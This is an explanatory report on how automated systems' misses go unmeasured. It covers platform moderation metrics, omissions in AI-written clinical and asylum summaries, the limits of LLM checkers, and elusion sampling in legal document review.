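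Suppose a platform ranks posts for review by multiplying the chance of a violation by a severity from 1 to 10 and by the number of further views it expects. A post with a 20% chance of inciting violence, a severity of 10 and 5,000 expected views scores 10,000. A video with a 60% chance of impersonating a private person, a severity of 3 and 100 expected views scores 180. Moderators might review the post and run out of time before they reach the video, even though the video is three times as likely to be a violation. By the next day, the video has stopped spreading, so it ranks even lower.

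A short video posted to Instagram in September 2025, reportedly made with AI, shows a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear briefly visible. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation*, Meta's software flagged the video the day after it was posted. Two users then reported it, and one of them appealed when it stayed up, but none of this led to a human review. That user then went to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board says the user described the video as an impersonation of a friend, made without her consent.

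When Meta's experts reviewed the video, they concluded that it did not break the company's rule on adult nudity, so the case is not clear evidence that the software missed a violation. But the video had received a flag, two reports and an appeal before anyone at Meta considered whether it broke a rule.

Software can also decide the outcome of user reports. The Oversight Board's *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots* describes three Facebook posts from the summer of 2024 that users reported for hate speech or incitement. Meta's automated tools kept all three up and then rejected the users' appeals, and no person reviewed any of the posts. The Board later overturned Meta's decision, and Nation.Cymru reports that Meta said it would comply. User reports are a much weaker safeguard if the software that handles them has the same blind spots as the original classifier.

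### What the proactive rate leaves out

Platforms often publish a "proactive rate". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. If automation finds $A$ of the removed posts first and user reports lead to the removal of another $U$, then

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{A}{A+U}.$$

Harmful posts that stay up don't appear in this formula. The table shows three invented platforms.

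| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 1,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed, found first by automation | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Removed after a user report | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful posts left up | 100 | 9,000 | 9,040 |

The first two platforms have the same proactive rate, although one leaves up 90 times as many harmful posts as the other. The third has the highest rate only because it acts on fewer user reports.

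Meta's *How technology detects violations* gives a proactive rate above 90% for most types of violation. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, with a proactive rate of 99.3%. That implies about 37 billion uploads. TikTok's percentages would be the same if another 0.1% of uploads, or 37 million videos, broke the rules and stayed up.

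The share of removals made by automation has the same limitation. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. Because that percentage covers only removed videos, it doesn't measure the share of all harmful videos that automation catches.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on moderation. According to Global Dating Insights' summary of TikTok's report for the second half of 2025, the company removed about 112 million items, and its systems acted on 93.8% of "all violating content" without human review. That percentage can only cover violations that TikTok identified. The 112 million total includes comments for the first time, so comparing it with earlier totals could falsely suggest that TikTok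 had become stricter.

### Sampling what users view

To estimate how much harmful material remains, a platform can label the violations in a random sample of what users view. Meta uses "prevalence" for the share of views that go to violating material. Unlike the prevalence of cancer among women arriving for screening, it reflects what people see despite moderation. A post with a million views counts as much as a million posts with one view each, so prevalence is a good measure of exposure but a poor guide to how many posts the software missed.

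In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content that broke the rules made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026. At 0.2%, someone who looks at 500 posts a day would see one such post daily on average. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the drop to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

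Measured prevalence can also change when users see the same things as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes this to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. YouTube's equivalent measure, the Violative View Rate, rose slightly in 2025 because YouTube had tightened its rules on gambling content.

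Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. This could make larger samples affordable. But if the AI that labels the sample has the same weaknesses as the AI that moderates posts, both will miss the same harmful posts, and the published figure will be too low. People could detect this by labeling some of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

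### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), written by a Facebook vice president, gives the company's explanation of why its systems failed. It is not an independent investigation, but it describes failures at several stages.

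The classifier did not flag the broadcast. Facebook had trained its software on thousands of examples of material such as nudity and terrorist propaganda, but it had few examples of this kind of video. Rosen points out that a more sensitive classifier might have flagged thousands of harmless streams of video games, and that reviewers could then have missed real violence among them, just as refinery operators can miss an important alarm during an alarm flood.

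User reports didn't help in time either. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported the video. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook reviewed recently live videos faster only if users reported them for suicide. The first users to report this one chose other reasons, so it went through a different procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but by then it had about 4,000 views.

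Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reports that Facebook then hashed the original video so that software could find and remove similar ones. People had edited the video to evade detection, filmed it from their screens or cut it into new versions, and Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct variants. The company added audio matching to catch copies that looked different but had the same soundtrack.

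In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them at upload. The software therefore blocked 80% of the copies Facebook found. Like the proactive rate, this figure excludes any copies Facebook never found.

Rosen rejected a broadcast delay like those on television. With millions of live broadcasts a day, nobody could watch them all during the delay, and the delay would also slow user reports. A delay would help only if someone or something could recognize an attack before it ended.

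### Languages and new kinds of abuse

A classifier may miss more violations in languages for which it has little training data. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that poor knowledge of a language and its context leads platforms to leave up harmful posts and remove harmless ones.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and its newer ones cover the languages of 98% of people online. The other 2% is more than 100 million people. Software may also be less sensitive in some of the languages it covers, missing slang or coded insults.

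A global prevalence figure can hide such a weakness. Suppose one language accounts for 1% of views and 1% of those views are of harmful posts, compared with 0.10% in all other languages. The global figure is then 0.109%, barely above 0.10%, although speakers of that language see harmful posts ten times as often. A platform would have to publish estimates by language to show the difference.

The software can miss new kinds of abuse for a similar reason, since it has few past examples to learn from. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake sexual images of real people. That count excludes any that Meta failed to catch.

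Better software sometimes finds what older software missed. Meta says one new AI system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which its review teams had caught. At that rate, the old system would have missed about 1.8 million attempts in a year.

### Meta's decision to remove less

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) announced that Meta would accept more misses in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes the two main changes to the software. Meta would stop scanning for every kind of violation and concentrate on illegal and severe ones, relying on user reports for the rest. It would also require "much higher confidence before taking down content".

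The first change removes whole categories of violation from automated detection, much as TD Bank left whole types of payment unmonitored, so the software's sensitivity to them falls to zero. The second change raises the threshold.

Meta's main reason was the number of mistakes. FIRE, a US free-speech organization, notes that Meta believed 10–20% of its millions of daily removals were wrong. Zuckerberg also argued that governments and the media had pushed for too much censorship. Meta dropped some restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, arguing that people could discuss them on television or in Congress.

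Free expression is a serious reason to set a high threshold. A wrongful removal silences someone who broke no rule, and it can be as hard to notice as a miss. TikTok says over 96% of the content its software removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it, so only the person who posted it could have noticed a mistake. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, equal to nearly 5% of those it removed. The number of wrongful removals is probably higher, because many people don't appeal.

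Leaving up a rude or mildly offensive post may do less harm than wrongly removing someone else's political opinion. This argument is weaker for threats and child abuse, and Meta kept automated detection for the most severe violations.

The digital-rights group EFF accepted part of this reasoning. It supported less reliance on automated flagging and more staff for appeals, but condemned Meta for loosening its rules selectively, in ways that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement. That may overstate the change, since Meta said it would still act on user reports. But a hateful post in a group whose members agree with it may never be reported.

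Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that moderation mistakes had halved in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. The digital-rights organization SMEX objects that this partly reflects Meta looking for fewer violations. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, and removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta had also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct, so some of the posts it no longer removed were no longer violations.

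The number of wrongful removals is not enough to judge the change. Suppose a platform used to remove 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, and now removes 400, 36 of them wrongly. Wrongful removals have fallen by 76%, but correct removals have also fallen, from 850 to 364.

The share of removals that are correct, which Meta calls precision, is more informative. In mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If Meta's earlier estimate used the same measure, the share of removals that are mistakes has fallen from 10–20% to 8–9%. That is a much smaller improvement than the 75% fall in the number of US mistakes might suggest.

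Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. The number of wrongful removals could still be large, because users posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

It is harder to establish whether users saw more harmful material. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook. The first two figures come from a summary by AllMind AI, and the explanation for the third quarter of 2025 comes from a passage of Meta's report quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

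| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | A spike in March, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The published figure roughly tripled in 18 months, but the biggest jump came when the labelling changed, so not all of the increase can be blamed on the new policy. The early rise is better evidence that the policy had a downside, because Meta partly attributes that rise to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Meta could separate the two effects by relabelling its 2024 samples with the new method and publishing the result.

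The figures also can't show how users experienced the change in rules. If a platform allows a kind of post it used to ban, those posts no longer count toward prevalence, however many people see them or find them harmful.

### Replacing moderators with AI

Platforms are now giving AI many of the cases that used to go to people. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that AI handles half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wants to raise that to 90% by the end of 2026. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) says the 90% applies only to specific kinds of content, which would be a much smaller change.

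In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds more workers as TikTok and Meta turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

AI may well be better at much of this work. In Meta's early tests, its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Automation also spares moderators some of the worst material. At TikTok, the number of shocking and graphic videos that moderators had to remove fell by 60% during 2024.

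Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys only systems that consistently do better than existing methods. People will still write the rules, check the systems and make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

But comparing AI with reviewers can't reveal a kind of abuse that neither recognizes. TikTok's staff investigate new kinds of harmful content, write rules to detect them, and correct the software's mistakes. The software learns from those corrections. A platform that cuts this work along with routine review could keep a high proactive rate even as its software misses new kinds of abuse.

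## What AI-written summaries leave out

Software that writes summaries leaves out parts of a case rather than whole cases, and a reader who never opens the source won't see those parts. A doctor may sign a note that an AI drafted from a recording of the consultation, and an official may decide a claim after reading a summary of a 50-page interview.

In research on summaries, an omission is a relevant fact missing from the summary, whether or not its absence leads the reader to make an omission error.

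Omissions in a summary are harder to check than fabrications. If a note says that a patient is allergic to aspirin, a reader who doubts it can search the transcript for "aspirin". But if the note leaves out an allergy that the patient described, the reader has no statement to doubt or word to search for, and can find the omission only by comparing the whole transcript with the note.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, also suggests that omissions are especially hard to identify because reviewers have to notice what is missing. It cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may work less well for omissions, since a misheard word is at least visible on the page.

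### How a fact goes missing

In one consultation, a clinician told a patient that sudden weight gain was a warning sign that called for urgent contact. The AI-written note instead linked the weight gain to the instructions for booking a routine appointment. The example comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of errors by three AI scribes, products that draft clinical notes from consultations.

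Software can lose a warning like this in several ways:

- It mishears the sentence or doesn't extract the warning as a separate fact.
- It extracts the warning but judges it too unimportant to record.
- It judges the warning important, but other facts fill the available space.
- It keeps the warning but softens it, as happened here.

If the warning is missing, the reader can't tell which of the first three happened. The developer needs to know, because better audio won't help if the software captured the warning but rated it unimportant. A count of omissions can also exclude softened warnings. Fox and colleagues classed the weight-gain example as wrong output, not as an omission, because the note does mention weight gain.

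Some omissions may come from a product's format. In 53 of the census's findings, a note left out the diagnosis the clinician had given. One note contained the advice for gastroenteritis but never mentioned gastroenteritis. All 53 findings came from the same product, and both of its note templates had the problem.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of summary length. The researchers had an AI model label important source sentences that were missing from summaries. Summaries of doctor-patient conversations had a little over half as many sentences as their sources, and 11.4% of source sentences were important but missing. For one set of hospital discharge summaries, a tenth as long as their sources, the figure was 61%. That is about 219 missing sentences for a summary of 36 sentences, so no summary of that length could have included them all.

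### A census of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations with actors or fictional patients through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note twelve times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models from different developers then reviewed the 5,898 that it rated important enough, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements.

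This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study reviewed a sample of 12 findings of all kinds and upheld every one.

In three earlier audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. Fox and colleagues warn that their low count of omissions for the three scribes may come from the study's method, and may not mean that these scribes leave out less than older products. The reviewing models confirmed 32.2% of the possible dose errors but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. Confirming a dose error meant comparing two numbers, while confirming an omission required a judgment that the note should have included the fact.

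The researchers had an AI model re-examine 40 of the omissions that the reviewers had rejected. It classed 17 as immaterial, nine as facts this kind of note didn't need, and ten as facts stated elsewhere in the note. It classed three others as wrongly rejected and the last as not a real omission.

The number of errors the reviewing model confirmed depended heavily on its instruction. On a sample of the notes, it confirmed 9.3% of possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal check before signing. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

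But omissions made up only 22% to 34% of confirmed errors under every standard the researchers tried, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gap between this census and the earlier audits. The earlier auditors may have searched for omissions differently, or the products they tested may have left out more. The gap is much smaller when measured by the share of notes affected. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues cited in the census, physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes.

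### Disagreement about what matters

Clinicians also disagree about which missing facts are important. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians independently judged 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. A hospital that counted omissions either clinician considered meaningful would report about twice as many as one that required both to agree.

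Written criteria can help AI models agree on how serious an omission is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to the census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models grade how serious it would be to lose particular facts. Without criteria, two models agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although the models and some of the facts had also changed.

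Even when people agree on a rubric, they still have to decide whose needs it should reflect. One note in the census left out a clinician's instruction that the patient stay off work. The next doctor may not need that instruction, but the patient may need it to explain an absence to an employer.

### Language models as checkers

Checking every note by hand takes time, so developers often use a second language model to compare the note with the transcript. The companion study tested how well this works. The researchers started with notes they had checked and repaired, then removed, added or altered one fact in a note. This produced 293 notes with an omission and 202 with a wrong statement.

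In the first test, eight versions of a checker each rated the complete note and the flawed note separately. A checker that guessed would rate the flawed note lower half the time. The eight versions rated it lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained a wrong statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out.

In practice, a checker has only one note and must decide whether to flag it. The researchers tried five remedies for the missed omissions.

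| Remedy | Share of notes with an omission that the checker flagged | Share of complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | Rose from 1–10% to 5–42% | Rose from 2–9% to 6–32% |
| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | Fell from 10–42% to 1–8% | Fell from 7–32% to 2–7% |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Rose by at most 4 points | Changed by less than 2 points |
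| Add an instruction to report omissions | Rose from 13% to 26% | Stayed at 12% |
| Let software rewrite the best checker's instructions | Fell from 13% to 8% on new notes | Stayed at 6% |

Most of these changes did little except make the checker more or less likely to flag any note, complete or not. The explicit instruction improved detection, but the checker still flagged one in eight complete notes.

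Fox and colleagues suggest that a checker asked whether anything is missing does badly because an omission leaves no text to examine. They had more success splitting the question into smaller ones. In one method, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step grades each fact's importance, and a third checks whether the note contains it. If a critical fact is missing, the system flags the note and names the fact. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

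A method that costs about a tenth as much uses one set of instructions, which tells the model to list the facts and then check them. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, but it gives only a score and doesn't name what is missing. The instruction-rewriting software had produced these instructions in an early search, but they seemed useless then because the researchers had not let the model reason at length before it answered.

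The list of facts accounted for only part of the improvement. When an ordinary checker was given such a list but still gave one overall score, its success rate in the paired test rose from 57% to 63%. With a separate answer for each fact, the success rate was 79%.

Of 57 notes in which a fact was missing from its main place but survived elsewhere, the first method flagged none and the second flagged four. These omissions still matter because the surviving mention was usually under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the list of allergies won't see one mentioned in the discussion of treatment.

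The results may understate what newer models can do. Most of the tests used one family of models without extended reasoning. An ordinary checker from another family caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2%, although it too was much better at catching wrong statements.

The researchers also tried the cheaper method on real notes from the census. At its original threshold, it flagged 44% of the notes in which the census had found no errors. With a stricter threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. Suppose it checks 1,000 notes at those rates, and 154 have an omission, as in the census. It flags about 50 of the 154, along with 44 other notes. Of the 906 notes it doesn't flag, 104 still have an omission. The lack of a flag lowers the risk only from 15.4% to 11.5%, so it isn't a good reason to skip reading the transcript.

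### What people miss

Human reviewers miss many omissions too. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

This seems to conflict with the idea that omissions are harder to catch, possibly because the physicians didn't have the source document alongside the draft. A false statement is easier to check only if the reader has something to check it against. Without the source, catching either kind of error may depend on what the reader happens to know or notice. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who could see the source found 50.4% of omissions without help. The tasks were different, so the source may not account for all of that improvement.

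Clinicians also leave facts out of the notes they write. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, and the models flagged at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the British notes, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. No person confirmed these counts, and a good note can leave out much of a conversation. The study also used a different standard from the census, so the results don't show that clinicians write worse notes than the scribes.

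Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human notes more directly. According to the census, 30 raters scored notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on the same five cases. The raters did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, and they scored the human notes higher on every measure. However, the scores measured general quality rather than omissions in particular, and in an earlier study two raters using a similar scale hardly agreed at all.

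### Asylum decisions

In 2024, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested a language model that summarizes asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with a summary spent 23 fewer minutes (32%) reviewing each transcript than a comparison group. That implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72.

Technical specialists checked all the summaries before the officials saw any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full human check. Without that check, officials would receive about 90 such summaries in every 1,000 if the rate stayed the same.

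A quality check on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and the worst summaries had already been removed. None of the officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision. That is weak evidence about omissions, because an official who never learned of a missing fact couldn't report the effect of leaving it out. Of 26 survey respondents, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information.

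Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records an April 2026 question about how the department would stop summaries with missing information from reaching caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris, cited the "Human in the Loop" principle and said that officials could not use the tool to decide a claim. An official who reads the whole transcript can catch what the summary left out. But the tool saves time by speeding up that reading, and the principle doesn't establish how carefully officials still read.

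The applicant may be the person most likely to notice a missing fact. According to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration-law information service, the department doesn't show applicants the summaries. The lawyers also understood that it doesn't tell applicants about the AI. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that omissions could affect cases in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. The group also reports that the department refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model, so outsiders can't see which facts the model is supposed to keep.

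The pilot was too small to fully test whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. Researchers could test the summaries directly by changing only the nationality or sex in a transcript and comparing which facts the model leaves out.

### A missing authority in a legal draft

Lawyers who use AI to draft court documents face the same difficulty. New York's courts adopted a policy in March 2026 that includes a model rule for judges. If a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes.

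In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that such a review can't reveal a controlling authority (a decision the court must follow) or an important fact that the draft leaves out. A lawyer can look up every case cited in the draft and still not learn of one that should have been there. Williams concludes that the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the work. Williams also cites a New York judge who called it a major problem that AI-generated filings neglect controlling appellate decisions.

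The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a specialist may remember the missing case and an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for it. These safeguards are weakest for people without lawyers, who may be relying on AI because they have no other help. Reviewers can check for omissions more systematically when the software searches a fixed set of documents, because they can estimate how many relevant ones it missed. This is harder with a legal brief, because there is no complete list of the arguments and authorities it might have included.

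### Partial remedies

A form with required fields makes some omissions visible as blanks. If every note must have entries for allergies, medication, diagnosis and warning signs, a doctor can spot an empty one without reading the transcript. But the scribes in the census sometimes invented information to fill gaps. When one patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. The form therefore needs an option such as "not established". A form also can't list in advance every fact that might matter in one person's asylum claim.

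Links from each statement to its source make fabrications easier to check. The Home Office's summaries had no links, and some officials said the summaries saved little time as a result. But a fact missing from the summary has no link, so to help readers catch omissions, the software has to highlight passages in the source that seem important and that the summary doesn't cover.

Bedi and colleagues tested this in 75 reviews by clinicians. With the highlighting, clinicians found 60.3% of omissions themselves, up from 50.4%, and reviews took no longer. Coverage reached 79.0%, apparently because it also counts omissions that the software highlighted but the clinicians didn't identify.

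The amount of highlighting limits the benefit. In separate tests, the software highlighted 26% to 29% of the sentences in shorter documents but 62% to 72% in longer ones, which leaves most of a longer document to read. The software also missed about a tenth of the omissions. Readers may start to skip whatever isn't highlighted.

Reading the source first should prevent more omission errors, because the reader then knows what the summary ought to contain. None of these studies tested this approach, and it would use up much of the time a summary is meant to save. Writing down a few essential facts before opening the summary would be quicker.

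A doctor who checks an AI-written note straight after a consultation can compare it with what they heard, while they still remember it, but a colleague who opens it a month later may have only the note. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes.

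## Measuring misses among cases nobody reviewed

All of a filter's misses are among the cases that nobody reads. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on statistical studies that use AI-labelled records, says it is common to check only the flagged records. It warns that the errors that bias a study's results may be among the unflagged ones.

### Why sensitivity looks too high

If people check only the flagged cases, they record no misses, and the filter appears to have a sensitivity of 100%.

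Checking some cleared cases doesn't solve this if analysts treat all the checked cases as one sample. In the earlier worked example, a filter screens a million cases, flags 950 of the 1,000 real problems and clears 959,090 cases, including the other 50 problems. Suppose people check every flagged case and a random tenth of the cleared ones, and find five misses in that tenth. Pooling the results gives a sensitivity of 950 out of 955, or 99.5%. But because only a tenth of the cleared cases were checked, each miss found represents ten, so the correct estimate is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.

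Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated the effect of treating checked patients as representative of all patients when evaluating algorithms that search hospital records for a disease. Across 162 scenarios, this mistake overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points. It also made false alarms look far more common than they were, because the checked sample contained every flagged patient but only a few of the others.

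Medical statisticians call the problem verification bias. Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone learns. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the two ideas to papers from 1983 and 2017. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) gives an example from criminal courts, where researchers can learn whether a defendant reoffended before trial only if the court released them.

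Analyzing the flagged cases more carefully can't show how many real problems are among the cleared ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections with identical flagged cases. In one, the cleared cases may contain no real problems, while in the other every cleared case is a real problem. No calculation based on the flagged cases can tell the two collections apart.

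### Random samples of cleared cases

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the cleared cases. In US lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, and software often decides which documents a lawyer reads. Lawyers call this check an elusion test, because it estimates the elusion rate, the share of relevant documents among those the software set aside. The law firm Sidley describes a 2023 patent case in which an order required one company to redo part of its document production and run an elusion test.

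If the filter flags $F$ real problems and clears $N_0$ cases, and people find $k$ real problems in a random sample of $n$ cleared cases, then

$$\text{misses} \approx N_0 \times \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{F}{F + N_0\,k/n}.$$

When misses are rare, the sample will often contain none even if some exist. If the elusion rate is $p$, the chance of finding no misses in a sample of $n$ cases is about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ reaches $3/n$. Statisticians therefore use $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on the rate when the sample contains no misses, which is known as the rule of three.

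The table applies this to the worked example, treating the 950 flagged problems as known.

| Cleared cases sampled | Chance of finding none of the 50 misses | Upper bound on misses if none found | Lowest sensitivity consistent with that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98% | 9,591 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 86% | 959 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 288 | 77% |
| 27,000 | 24% | 107 | 90% |

Finding no problems in 3,000 cleared cases is consistent with a filter that misses half of all problems, though a manager might conclude from it that the filter is nearly perfect. If the sample contains one problem, the estimate becomes 320 misses and a sensitivity of 75%. A sample of this size can't produce an estimate close to the true 95%.

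Another drawback of the bottom row is that the filter has only a 24% chance of passing a test that requires 27,000 clean cases, even though its sensitivity is above 90%. An auditor could allow a few misses and take a larger sample, but would need roughly 150,000 cases for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is at least 90%. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 2,500 hours, compared with about 680 hours to read everything the filter flags.

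Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, without assumptions about where the misses are, no other way of choosing cases avoids this much reading. To rule out $m$ misses when there are none, an auditor has to read a number of cleared cases roughly proportional to $N_0/m$, even if the auditor uses each result to choose the next case.

Elusion tests are much more practical when real problems are common. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Auditors read a sample of 300 unflagged sentences and find none that are relevant. They also read a sample of 500 flagged sentences and find 100 that are. Those 800 readings are enough to show with 95% confidence that the software found at least 85% of the relevant sentences. One relevant sentence among the 300 would lower that figure to about 79%.

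A random sample can also include both flagged and cleared cases. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, a language model screened abstracts, and an engineer then judged a random 322 of them without seeing the model's decisions. The model had rejected two of the 53 that the engineer accepted, or 3.8%. With only 53 relevant abstracts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 13%.

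### What courts accept as validation

A 2018 order in a price-fixing case about chicken set out one of the more complete procedures. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a party that used software to exclude documents had to draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer had rejected
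- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review

An expert on the case then judged all 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing where each came from or how anyone had labelled it. An expert who knows that a document comes from the excluded pile may expect it to be irrelevant and read it less carefully. Multiplying the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its pile gives an estimate of how many relevant documents that pile contains. These estimates are then used to estimate recall for the whole process, including people's mistakes.

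The order treats a recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what others contain, since a filter that misses a single confession does more harm than one that misses ten copies of a routine email.

Other protocols limit the elusion rate itself, which can be misleading. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol* (2026), a California court approved a protocol in July 2026 that requires sampling at 95% confidence and sets a maximum elusion rate of 3%. In the worked example, a filter that flagged nothing would pass, because only 0.1% of all cases are problems. The limit can be weak even if 5% of documents are relevant. If software excludes 80,000 of 100,000 documents and 3% of the excluded documents are relevant, it has missed 2,400 of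 the 5,000 relevant documents.

Sample sizes can give false reassurance in the same way. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the worked example, two percent of the cleared cases is about 19,000 cases, 19 times the number of real problems. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall.

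An elusion test also covers only the stage it samples from. The chicken order assumed that the collection was complete, so its test couldn't detect relevant documents that earlier keyword searches had removed. Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* describes a better arrangement, in which defendants could use their chosen search terms if the searches and the software were tested together.

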